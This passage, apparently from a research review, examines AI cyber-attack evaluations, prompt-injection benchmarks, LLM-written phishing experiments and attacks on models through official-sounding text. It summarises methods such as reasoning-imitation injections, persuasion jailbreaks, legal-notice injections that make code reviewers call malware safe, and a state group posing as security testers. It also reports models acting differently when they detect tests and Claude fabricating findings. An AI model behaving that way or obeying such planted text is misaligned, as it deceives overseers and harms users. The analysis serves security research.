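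In other respects Zero Energy may have been harder or easier to attack than a real company. It was small and had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that many companies have, and Haigh suggested that it might be more secure than many live networks. But AISI had to turn off one of Windows' security features because it did not run well in the simulation, and an error in the network setup gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to work to reach. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get the released versions to do.

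AISI describes Zero Energy as a hardened network, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the same model had no success against "fully hardened targets" in Irregular's own tests. Both findings can be true if the two testers mean different things by "hardened", so readers need to know which defences were running before they can use either result.

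The attacker's budget also affects realism. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower with different amounts of computing. Each tenfold increase in computing brought a roughly similar gain in performance, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau. AISI capped its later runs on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens (short pieces of text that models process), and an attacker willing to pay for more would probably get further.

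### FrontierBreach

The model is again the target in *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark that appeared in November 2026. Its maker, PromptArmor, sells AI security, so it benefits commercially when models look vulnerable. The benchmark plants attacks in long office tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark of professional work. In one type of task, the model analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacks are based on ones PromptArmor's analysts have found in real products. The attacker may be trying to steal data, install ransomware or tamper with a system.

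PromptArmor first tested 21 models, and the attacks succeeded in 34.9% of test cases on average. The rates ranged from 4.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 91.4% for Grok 4.5. Gemini 4 Carbon, added later, had a rate of 2.4%. PromptArmor advertises the benchmark partly on its high success rates against leading models, so the 34.9% reflects both PromptArmor's effort to find attacks that work and the models' weakness. It is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed against real offices.

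The comparison between models is more useful, but the benchmark's confidence intervals look too narrow. Every rate on the leaderboard matches a whole number of successes out of 210, which fits 42 test cases run five times each. For a model with a 50% rate, PromptArmor gives an interval of plus or minus 7.1 percentage points, close to the 6.8 points that come from treating all 210 runs as independent. But five runs of the same case are not independent. If a model always gave the same result on a repeated case, there would in effect be only 42 observations, and the interval would be about plus or minus 15 points.

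The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of repeats per case and ρ is how strongly the repeats agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always). With five repeats and ρ at 0.5, the 210 runs count as 70, and the interval is about 12 points either way. The leaderboard also gives equal intervals to models with equal rates, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5, which both have a rate of 10.0% and an interval of 4.2 points. A method that allowed for repeats would usually give them different intervals, because their repeats are unlikely to agree to the same extent. PromptArmor therefore seems to have treated the repeats as independent.

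That would be reasonable if the question were only how a model performs on these 42 cases. But a buyer wants to know how it would perform on other office work, and for that the number of different cases matters more than the number of runs. The large differences remain after the correction. GPT-6 Astra's 7.6% is clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's 33.3% even if repeated runs of a case always give the same result. But ten models have rates between 30.0% and 39.0%, and their order means little even with PromptArmor's own intervals.

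### What realism costs

A realistic test takes a lot of skilled work to build and may not stay useful for long. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Running the test was cheap by comparison, with a median cost per run of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Zero Energy can still separate strong models by time and cost, but no longer by whether they succeed.

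Long tests take so much time that testers usually run few of them, which makes the results hard to repeat. When Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% interval for its true success rate ran from about 7% to 65%. For the newer checkpoint's 6 of 10, it ran from about 26% to 88%. If the two checkpoints had been equally capable, chance alone would have split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The rise from 3 to 6 therefore does not establish that the newer checkpoint was stronger, though AISI had other evidence for this, since that checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower. GPT-5.5's result on The Last Ones also changed, from 2 of 10 in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* to 3 of 10 in AISI's May figures. Counting the steps completed as well as the finished runs helps, because testers learn more from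 knowing that a run stopped at step 22 than from knowing only that it failed.

Live tests are even harder to repeat. Once a bank's security staff know how the red team got in, running the same attack again measures what they learned from the first one.

Test scenarios can also leak into a model's training data, and the model may then succeed by recalling the answers instead of working them out. Irregular keeps CyScenarioBench private for this reason, but secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The team that exposed the faulty checker in the Arena's fake FedEx scenario could do so because it had the scenarios. Nobody outside Irregular can check CyScenarioBench that way without Irregular's permission. One compromise is to give an independent reviewer the full set and publish only the results of the review.

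A model may also behave differently in a test than in real use if it can tell them apart. Reviewers of agent transcripts have found models behaving as if the setting were a simulation. The clues can be small, such as a company whose staff have no email older than last week. Suppose, for illustration, that a planted instruction succeeds 1% of the time when a model recognizes a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't, and that the model recognizes 60% of test runs. The measured rate would be 4.6% (0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 10%), while the rate in actual use would be 10%. Testers can search the transcripts for runs where the model mentions being tested and report those separately, but a model may respond to the clues without mentioning them.

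This is partly a reason to make simulations more realistic, since better ones leave fewer clues. It is also a reason to test finished products in actual use, as TIBER-EU does with banks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the closest example among AI systems, a public bounty for attacks on complete commercial agents.

Live testing carries the greatest risk of harm to people who never agreed to take part, but simulations carry some risk too, because they contain a model only if their builders set up the boundary correctly. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that tests they had misconfigured had reached real companies. AISI also made a configuration mistake in Zero Energy, which let models get further into the simulated company than intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as saying that it ran every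 evaluation with the internet off, so the mistake gave the models no route to a real company.

Cutting off the internet also makes a test less realistic. AISI points out that most organisations rely on cloud services for things like logging in, and a network with no outside connection can't include them. Testers could imitate those services inside the closed network, but that would take more work, and the imitations wouldn't behave exactly like the originals. When the model is the attacker, that loss of realism seems worth accepting, because a test connected to the internet could damage an uninvolved company, which is the kind of harm the testing is supposed to help prevent.

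### The case for simpler tests

Given these drawbacks, a developer could reasonably prefer simpler tests, which are cheap, give every model the same conditions, and can be run thousands of times. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) offers a careful version of this approach. Its "threat snapshots" freeze an agent's work at the moment when an attack could take effect and test only what the model does next. For the catering assistant, the snapshot would be the moment it has just opened the rival's message. The researchers drew on 194,331 different attacks collected from the public to build a benchmark, then compared 34 models on it. Running each model through a realistic campaign enough times to compare them would take far longer.

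AISI also uses simple tests, a set of short, self-contained hacking tasks, to estimate how fast models are improving. It couldn't use its cyber ranges for this because it had only two. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. To keep results comparable over the years, AISI limits each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, although it knows this understates what the models can do.

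The drawback of that comparability became clear in May, when Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with the limit. Without the limit, AISI says, success rates were so high that it could no longer calculate the measure. GPT-6 Astra similarly scored 100% in two of Irregular's three categories of single tasks. Once the leading models all score near 100%, a simple test can't distinguish them. Realistic tests have the same problem, as Zero Energy showed, and they cost much more to replace.

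A bigger concern is that a simple test may accurately rank models on something buyers don't care about. A buyer who relied on the single-message results that Conley and Chang (2026) reported for Cisco in *Proprietary Problems* would have compared models under the same conditions, but might have chosen the one that does worse in a long conversation.

Neither argument rules out using both. A developer can run snapshots on every new version of a model, since a sudden rise in failures is worth knowing about even if the test is artificial. Before giving the model access to customers' mail or money, the developer can run a smaller number of full scenarios with the product's real filters and tools switched on. Running some of the same models through both would show whether snapshot results predict full-scenario results. If they do, the developer can run full scenarios less often. Otherwise, a good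 snapshot score is a poor reason to release the product.

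## Why people trust official-looking text and how attackers use that trust

Experiments with real people give some idea of what Irregular's simulated employees ought to fall for. In these experiments the attacker uses a language model, and most of them study *phishing*, fraudulent messages meant to make someone open a link, give up a password or send money. *Spear phishing* is phishing tailored to one recipient.

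A phishing message needs a *pretext*, an invented story that makes a malicious request look legitimate. For example, an attacker who wants a caterer to open a link might pose as the local food safety office and tell her that her registration is about to lapse. The message will probably also contain *authority cues*, features such as the sender, format or tone that make a text look official or expert. A pretext can work without them, since the caterer would also readily believe a stranger who pretends to be planning a wedding, even though a customer has no authority over her.

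If she says afterwards that the food safety message "looked real", she could mean at least four things, which differ in how hard they were to fake before language models.

| Ground for trust | What she relied on | What faking it used to take |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The name of the food safety office | Typing the name |
| Form | A logo, a reference number, the usual layout | Copying a genuine letter |
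| Fluent expert tone | Correct terms and no clumsy sentences | Someone who writes well and knows the field |
| Fit with her own work | Her firm's name, the kind of kitchen she runs | Research on her in particular |

Language models make it much easier for attackers to write in a convincing tone and fit a message to its context, but they help little with inventing a false name or copying a logo.

### The argument from cost

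The argument that language models make official-looking text more dangerous starts from the fact that readers can't check most of their mail. A caterer doesn't have time to phone the food safety office about every message, so she judges messages partly by how they read. That is sensible only if genuine messages read well more often than fraudulent ones do. According to the argument, they did for a long time, because fluent, well-informed text took skill and time, and fraudsters who wrote to thousands of people mostly didn't bother. Good writing was therefore some evidence, though weak, that a message was genuine. Now that a model can produce such text with little effort, good writing no longer distinguishes genuine messages from fraudulent ones, and anyone who still treats it as evidence will trust too much.

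The odds that a polished message is genuine equal the odds for any message, multiplied by the share of genuine messages that are polished and divided by the share of fraudulent ones that are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 messages asking the caterer to open a link are fraudulent, so the starting odds are 19 to 1 in favour of genuine. If 80% of genuine messages are polished but only 5% of fraudulent ones are, polish raises the odds sixteenfold, to 304 to 1. If fraudsters also reach 80%, the odds for a polished message stay at 19 to 1, and one polished message in 20 is fraudulent, up from one in 305. Clumsy text also stops being a warning, because the share of clumsy messages that are fraudulent falls from one in five to one in 20, the same as for all messages.

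It is doubtful that the work of writing convincing messages used to hold fraudsters back, since they got results without polish or research. In 2024 the Technical University of Braunschweig, in Germany, sent its staff two ordinary password-reset templates as training, and 5.3% and 7.0% of the recipients clicked. The claim is more plausible for messages tailored to their recipients. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the security company Barracuda that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches. Barracuda sells protection against such emails, so the estimate deserves some caution, but it is consistent with the idea that tailored messages were effective and took too much work to send to everyone.

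There is better evidence that tailored phishing has become cheaper. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), timed themselves researching four people and writing each a personalized email by hand. It took about 34 minutes per person, or about $19 at the average US wage. Their automated system did the same job for about four cents. They estimate that building such a system takes 260 hours of skilled work, or about $16,000. That comes to $16 per message for 1,000 targets and about 32 cents for 50,000, so the saving depends on scale, which affects who is profitable to attack.

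Criminals already use language models to improve the tone of their writing. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed people who had worked inside scam operations in Southeast Asia. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported that workers used ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish their writing, translate it and draft replies.

That leaves the claim that readers still trust text of this kind.

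### What cheap personalisation achieves

Czybik and colleagues tested it on the 7,741 employees of the university in Braunschweig, as part of its regular phishing training. A week before the first message, the staff received training material and an undated warning that an exercise was coming. Over the next two weeks, the researchers sent each of them one phishing email. They had found public information online about 4,010 of the employees. The other 3,731 received a generic message, either a password-reset notice like the ones in earlier training or a survey invitation that a model had written.

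The researchers divided the 4,010 recipients at random. A senior researcher wrote personal emails to 100 of them, with seven minutes for each and the same information the models had. Another 600 received one of the generic messages as a control. Small, freely available models automatically personalised the emails sent to the remaining 3,310. Anyone who clicked reached a page that explained the exercise.

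The study's main click rates are 3.9% for generic messages, 10.0% for machine-personalised ones and 24.2% for hand-personalised ones. The 3.9% is a poor baseline for the other two because most generic messages went to staff with no public information about them, who may differ in other ways. The 10.0% is also a share of messages sent, while the 3.9% is a share of messages delivered. The table counts delivered messages throughout and separates the two groups of staff.

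| Message | Recipients | Delivered | Clicked | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | No public information | 3,106 | 112 | 3.6% |
| Generic | Public information | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| Personalised by machine | Public information | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | Public information | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

Among comparable people, machine personalisation raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, which is less than double, although Czybik and colleagues write that it almost triples. Chance is unlikely to explain the gain, since the 95% interval for the difference is about 2 to 7 percentage points. But some of the gain may come from the subject matter. The generic emails were about a password or a survey, while most of the personalised ones were about conferences, collaborations and seminars, which may interest academics more whether or not the email mentions their research.

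The researchers also put their sending server on the spam filter's list of approved senders. This probably gave the emails little advantage, because the filter flagged only one of the 3,949 that the researchers exposed to it.

The handwritten emails did much better than the machine's, even allowing for the small sample (24 clicks out of 99, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 34%). Czybik and colleagues put the machine's cost at about $0.03 per email, or 30 cents per click, counting web searches and rented computing but not labor. Each handwritten email took seven minutes of work, which costs about $4 at the average US wage, or roughly $17 per click. The argument from cost only requires cheap text to work fairly well, and it did here.

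Heiding and colleagues found no gap in clicks between phishing emails written by people and those written by a language model. They recruited 101 volunteers through flyers and mailing lists around universities, offered them a $5 gift card, and asked for their institution and field. The volunteers agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" but did not know that the researchers would record their clicks. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25.

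The control group received an old spam message about a seminar, edited until email programs stopped blocking it, and 12% clicked. Another group received a message written by human experts that seemed to come from an esteemed researcher at a top university and offered a limited number of places on a project, and 54% clicked. The click rate was also 54% for emails that the automated system researched and wrote alone, and 56% when a person checked and sometimes corrected its emails.

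The experts and the machine tied, but with groups this small, the true difference could be as much as 28 points in either direction. A formatting mistake also changed how the link appeared in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and 72% of the people who received those clicked. That implies 8 clicks among those 11 and 5 among the other 13, or 38%. The human task also differed between the studies. These experts wrote one message for their whole group, while the researcher in Braunschweig wrote 100 separate ones. Both studies used models well behind those of late 2026, so they don't settle how experts and models would compare now, but both found that tailored messages get more clicks than generic ones.

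### When more detail stops helping

In Braunschweig, the people about whom the attacker knew most were the least likely to click, although they should have been the easiest to fool if emails persuade by fitting the reader's life. Czybik and colleagues split the recipients of machine-personalised emails into thirds by the length of the profile that the models had compiled. The click rate was 12.7% for the shortest profiles, 12.1% for the middle third and 6.3% for the longest.

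They suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles more freely, so fewer concrete facts reached the email. Their measurement gives this only slight support, because the typical email reused 17% of the words in a long profile and 18% in a shorter one. The published counts for the generic messages add up to a click rate of 5.5% for both people with long profiles and people with short ones, so those with long profiles were not warier in general. Whatever put them off was particular to the personalised emails. Professors with long public profiles may get more conference invitations than other staff and be more used to deleting them.

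The main variable in *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) was the amount of detail about the recipient used to write a phishing email. The researchers recruited 180 working adults in the United States through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. Each participant gave their name, employer, job title and duties, a coworker's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then wrote simulated phishing emails for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. At level 1 the model had only the employer. Level 2 added the person's name and job title, level 3 their duties, and level 4 the coworker and the project.

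The participants knew that every message was a fake. They rated how convincing each was from 0 to 100 and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. Four messages failed to arrive, which left 1,436 evaluations.

The mean rating rose from 56.6 at level 1 to 64.3 at level 4, with an estimated increase of 2.40 points per level (95% interval 1.29 to 3.51). The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% to 43.0%, though nearly all of the clear evidence for an increase was at level 4. Both gains are modest. Ratings of individual messages had a standard deviation of about 30, so 2.40 points per level is small compared with the variation between messages.

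The participants' comments help explain why. Of 329 remarks about personal relevance, 220 gave it as a reason to believe a message and 109 as a reason to doubt it. One person's email mentioned lesson plans, which weren't part of their job, and another's referred to an events team that their employer didn't have. The model had invented these plausible details and added them to the true facts that participants supplied.

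An attacker who gathers facts about a target from the web may also get some of them wrong. Heiding and colleagues judged 88% of their system's profiles accurate and sufficient and 8% thin, while 4% described the wrong person. Each added detail increases the risk of a mistake. If each detail has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a message with two details contains a mistake about 10% of the time, and one with eight about 34% of the time. A generic message avoids this risk but has fewer details to persuade the reader.

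### Whether authority is what persuades

Phishing advice usually warns against messages that seem to come from a boss, a bank or the IT department, on the theory that people obey authority. Francia and colleagues sorted the messages by apparent sender after collecting their data.

| Apparent sender | Messages | Mean rating | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| A department or organisation | 258 | 55.2 | 31.0% |
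| A named person | 878 | 59.9 | 35.1% |
| A named person who mentions the reader's coworker | 300 | 65.7 | 47.3% |

The departments came last, but they should have come first if official standing were the main thing that persuades people. But the comparison has a serious flaw, which Francia and colleagues point out. GPT-4o chose the senders itself, and all 300 messages from someone who mentioned the coworker came from level 4, where the model also had the most other information.

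At Level 4, participants said they would open the link in 154 of 358 messages. They said so for 142 of the 300 messages that fitted the coworker pattern (47%), but for only 12 of the other 58 (21%). Those 58 came either from a department or from a named person who didn't mention the coworker. The model had the same facts when it wrote them, so the amount of information available can't fully explain the difference. But the model may have used departments for particular kinds of request, such as account notices, and people may have distrusted the request rather than the sender. Of 161 comments about what a message asked for, 76% were negative. So were 58 of the 62 comments about the channel, often because participants expected a real request of that kind to come by phone or workplace chat.

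The result counts against the simplest version of the claim, that looking official is enough, but it doesn't show that authority has no effect. One participant wrote that a sender on the company's security team gave a message "the air of authority", though more comments on senders were negative (84) than positive (61). Francia and colleagues also cite earlier workplace tests in which authority and role influenced clicking. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, the expert email relied on a prestigious sender and did well, but it also offered research places to people at universities, so it may have succeeded as much because it was relevant. The sender was also the most common reason people in that study gave for suspicion.

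None of the three experiments varied the sender's authority while keeping the rest of the message the same. Researchers could do this by writing one pretext in four versions, from a department or a colleague, with or without a mention of someone the reader knows, and assigning the versions at random. Francia and colleagues recommend a design of this type. Until someone runs it, a reasonable reading is that authority gives people a reason to comply with a message they already believe, and that they believe it in large part because it fits their situation. If so, training staff to look for fake official notices could leave them unprepared for a casual note that mentions a colleague. Attackers also send official-sounding text to models. Knowing how their own office works helped these participants most, and models often lack that knowledge.

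### Rapport without authority

People can also come to trust a correspondent who claims no authority. In a romance-baiting scam, fraudsters build a friendship or romance by text over weeks, then steer the victim towards a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues imitated the trust-building stage with volunteers. Of the 32 who enrolled, 22 finished. Each spent seven days texting with two partners, for at least 15 minutes a day per partner. They believed both were people, but one was a language model. Neither partner posed as an official or an expert on the participant's affairs. The model's characters were a freelance software engineer and a social media consultant, and the human partners had similar ones.

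On the last day, the model and the human partner each recommended a harmless app. Of the 22 participants, 10 (46%) installed the model's recommendation and 4 (18%) installed the human's. In questionnaires, participants reported more emotional trust in the model than in the human (p = 0.004), while the difference in how reliable they found the two was less clear (p = 0.076). They had sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model, and one described it as "a very good listener".

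Rapport is the natural explanation, but the comparison wasn't quite even. The model recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and they gave different reasons. The human partners had six hours of training and chatted as part of their regular jobs, so they may have put in less effort than a real scammer would. The sample is also very small. Each person faced both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many complied with both. An exact test gives p = 0.03 if all four people who obeyed the human also obeyed the model, and p = 0.18 if none of them did.

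The argument from cost is also weaker for scams that depend on rapport. A tailored email costs a few cents in computing, but these scams need weeks of conversation with each victim. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was still the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were cheaper than access to models. Those interviews ended in 2025, and the comparison will change if model prices keep falling.

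### Why click rates differ and what a click is worth

Reported success rates for machine-written phishing range from about one person in ten to one in two, and much of the difference comes from the settings in which it was tested.

| | Czybik and colleagues | Heiding and colleagues | Francia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | University staff with regular phishing training | Volunteers from around universities | US workers recruited online |
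| What they expected | A phishing exercise in the coming weeks | Marketing emails they had agreed to receive | Simulated phishing, labelled as such |
| Where they read the messages | Their work inbox | Their own inbox | A survey page |
| What the researchers counted | Clicks | Clicks | A stated choice to open the link |
| Least tailored messages | 3.9% | 12% | 31.9% |
| Most tailored machine-written messages | 10.0% | 54% | 43.0% |

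Heiding and colleagues' volunteers had signed up for emails and named their field, so it was reasonable for them to open a link about it. The staff in Braunschweig had recently been warned, and Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people without a warning clicked more. Francia and colleagues' participants risked nothing by choosing the link, and the survey did not let them ignore a message, as many people do with email.

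Comparing messages within one study removes only some of these differences. Machine-tailored messages had a click rate about 4.7 times that of the control messages in the study by Heiding and colleagues, and about 1.8 times in Braunschweig. The ratios differ partly because Heiding and colleagues used reworked spam as the control, while the Braunschweig control imitated a notice about the university's own file-sharing service. Czybik and colleagues call their 10.0% a lower bound because they warned the staff and used modest models. That may be right for similar universities, but the rate at a hospital or a small firm could be higher or lower.

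A click also doesn't always lead to a loss. The person may see a login page and close it, or type a password that is useless without a second code. Heiding and colleagues found no credible estimate of how often a click on a phishing link pays off, so they borrowed the rates at which clicks turn into sales in legitimate marketing: 0.6% (low), 2.35% (median) and 7.9% (high). At a click rate of 54%, 1,000 emails would then bring the attacker between 3 and 43 payoffs. Their estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable depends on these assumptions. A stated intention is even weaker evidence of a loss than a click, since nobody in the survey had a real link to open.

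This is little comfort to an organisation, because one compromised account may be enough to let an attacker in. After the first click, the outcome depends on whether anyone raises the alarm, and the survey results give some reason for concern. Among participants who would not have opened the link, the share who would have reported the message fell from 37% at level 1 to 28% at level 4, while the share who would have deleted it rose from 14% to 20%. Reports fell from about 25% to about 16% of all evaluations. The Braunschweig study has no comparable figure, because staff had instructions to delete anything suspicious.

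## Official-sounding text aimed at models

A fake notice from the food safety office could fool the caterer, but it could also reach her email assistant, which reads her mail before she does. The assistant can't phone the office and may not have the date her registration is due, so it has less to check the notice against. It also processes text differently from a person, so different tactics may work on it.

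### How text that looks like a rule can pass for one

Instructions and data reach a model as a single text, so developers mark the parts with *role tags*, which label text as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. They train models to give these sources different weight. For example, a model should use an email that arrives through a tool as information for its answer, but never follow instructions in it.

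Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, 2026) argue that models identify a source mainly by how its text sounds. They recorded a model's internal activity while it processed identical passages under different tags, then trained a simple classifier on the recordings. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only what the tags changed. When they applied it to a conversation about gardening, it gave the model's reasoning passages, on average, an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning with correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the user's tag on every passage.

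They also attacked six OpenAI models with text that imitated a model's own reasoning. On 313 harmful requests, ordinary jailbreaks succeeded at most 4% of the time. The imitation succeeded more than 80% of the time on three models and between 17% and 52% of the time on the other three, all GPT-5 models. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). But when another model rewrote the same arguments in a different style, success fell from 61% to 10%. The rewriting may have made some arguments less clear, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large drop, since even absurd arguments usually worked.

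To a model, then, the most official text may be text that sounds like its developer, its user or the model itself. A planted text can imitate one of these without mentioning any institution. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% for the texts the classifier rated least confusing to 70% for those it rated most confusing.

One result seems to count against this account. Five of the six models obeyed ordinary planted commands at most 2% of the time, although those commands also imitated a user. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models having memorised common attacks, which would not protect them against unfamiliar ones.

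Role tags are also weak when nobody is attacking. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, gave six models contradictory formatting rules, such as a minimum of ten sentences from the developer and a maximum of four from the user. The models followed a single rule 75% to 91% of the time, but when two rules conflicted, they followed the developer's rule over the user's 10% to 46% of the time, averaged by model. Newer models may do better. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) reports that models that were poor at obeying the developer complied strongly with cues of authority or expertise in ordinary language.

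### Experiments on persuasion

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven principles of persuasion, including authority, liking and scarcity, would make GPT-4o mini comply with requests it should refuse, which were to insult the user or explain how to make a restricted substance. Each persuasive request had a control version without the principle. Over 28,000 conversations, the model complied with 33% of the control requests and 72% of the persuasive ones.

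To test authority, the user claimed that someone had promised the model would help. The model gave the insult 72% of the time when that person was a famous AI developer and 32% when he was an unknown man with no knowledge of AI. The 40-point gap compares a respected name with a discredited one, so it doesn't measure how much a famous name adds to a bare request. The bare request, which was the control for another principle, succeeded 19% of the time.

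A later, larger study, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Every request was for help making a regulated substance. The study included 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and version, or 126,000 in total.

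| Principle | Control | With the principle | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment (a smaller request first) | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof (others do it) | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity (little time left) | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity (a favour first) | 24% | 31% | 7 |
| All seven | 35.3% | 51.3% | 16 |

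The authority claim added 10 points in this study, a quarter of the gap in the first. The researchers attribute the smaller overall effect to the newer models' reasoning and to a harder request, since the first study had also included an easier one, for an insult. The wording of the authority claim also changed, so the two studies don't show how much more resistant models have become.

The unity test presented the person asking as either a relative or a stranger. Being a relative increased compliance more than authority did. Similarly, workers in the phishing survey found a message more convincing if it mentioned a coworker than if it came from a department. The researchers warn against ranking the principles, though, because each result depends on how they worded that principle.

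They also chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes explained, since the effect of persuasion is hard to see on requests a model always refuses. The 35.3% therefore doesn't measure how often these models help with dangerous chemistry in general, and the gain could be much smaller for requests they refuse firmly.

Authority also affects whether models stick to their answers. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) had users dispute models' answers to economics questions, sometimes while claiming to be experts. Models generally changed their answers more often when users claimed greater expertise. Two models did this regardless of how confident they had been, while for GPT-5.4 the claimed expertise affected only how sharply its rate of switching increased with its uncertainty.

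*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) discusses an experiment in which users' claims about their own skill had almost no effect, with differences of at most 4.4%. The paper attributes this to users vouching for themselves, and argues that a statement about what a board-certified physician thinks should carry more weight. If so, claims attributed to a third party are worth testing separately from users' claims about themselves.

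### Legal notices in computer code

*Abusing Legal Disclaimers to Trigger Prompt Injections*, by the security company Pangea, tests official-sounding text more directly. Pangea asked 12 models to review a program containing hidden code that would give an outsider control of the computer. A comment in the program told the reviewer to call the program safe. The testers then put this instruction inside text that looked like a legal notice, such as a copyright warning or a licence, and varied the developer's instructions to the model.

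| Planted instruction | Developer's instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | All 12 models flagged the code |
| In a legal notice | None | Several models called the code safe |
| In a legal notice | Review the code and warn of flaws | Some models did better and others worse |
| In a legal notice | The same, with safety above the user's wishes | One attack succeeded |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Microsoft's Phi 4 and Meta's Llama Guard 4 resisted every version, including a more elaborate one that misled GPT-4o even with the strongest instructions. Pangea also tested two coding tools that people use in practice. Google's gemini-cli judged a malicious project safe and recommended running the hidden code. GitHub Copilot described the program as a simple calculator.

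The results show that the attack can work, but not how often, because Pangea marks each combination only as a success or a failure and gives no number of attempts. Its notices also ordered the model to obey and to keep quiet about them, so some of the effect may come from those orders rather than from the legal appearance. Pangea sells a filter for such attacks and says it caught every one.

Official-looking rules have also worked outside Pangea's tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the report on the Arena, describes 11 similar attacks that posed as formal documents setting out new operating rules. They succeeded in eight scenarios and against five models.

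### Spies who posed as security testers

An attacker can also claim an official role in conversation. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

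The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive testing. They were Claude's own users, so this was a jailbreak. The pretext was plausible because real security firms make similar requests and nothing in the conversation could prove who was asking.

Anthropic calls this role-play the key to the deception, but the group also split each attack into small technical jobs that looked routine on their own. The report doesn't separate the effects of the two tactics, so we can't tell from it how far Claude would have gone if the operators had claimed no role. Their sustained activity, which a false job title couldn't hide, eventually gave them away, and this is a reason to monitor an account's behaviour over time as well as judging each request.

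### When people trust the model's reports

GTG-1002's operators also had to check Claude's results, which slowed them down. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

An ordinary user is less likely to check. Dziemian and colleagues point out that users mostly see only an agent's final message, and that the log of its actions is usually too long and complex to inspect. A hijacked assistant can therefore hide a client's message and still give the caterer a tidy summary of the rest. Models in the Arena produced such reports, but a language model judged whether they were convincing, and nobody measured whether people believed them.

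A model's tone can hide errors even when no outsider has hijacked it. In October 2023 the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, and the non-profit Humane Intelligence asked 40 postgraduates in health and climate science to get Meta's Llama 2 to produce scientific misinformation. In two hours they submitted more than 260 responses, most of which contained apparent misinformation. The Royal Society's May 2024 report, *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation*, says that a scholarly, authoritative style, combined with poor handling of uncertainty and sources, could create an "illusion of trustworthiness" that hid errors, particularly from non-experts.

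Some responses included invented abstracts of scientific articles. In another exchange, a participant playing a well-meaning member of the public asked about long COVID, and the model replied that it did not exist. A worried patient might miss that mistake, though a specialist would notice it.

The participants were trying to produce bad answers, so the share of bad answers is not an error rate for ordinary use. They tested one model, and the exercise did not measure how many non-experts the answers would have fooled. Participants noticed that niche scientific terms got past a fair number of the model's safeguards. The model might have been responding to an expert tone, but the safeguards may just have screened for more familiar words.

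### Whether models trust in the human sense

People who accept an agent's report trust it in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear whether a model that accepts an official-looking notice trusts it in the same sense.

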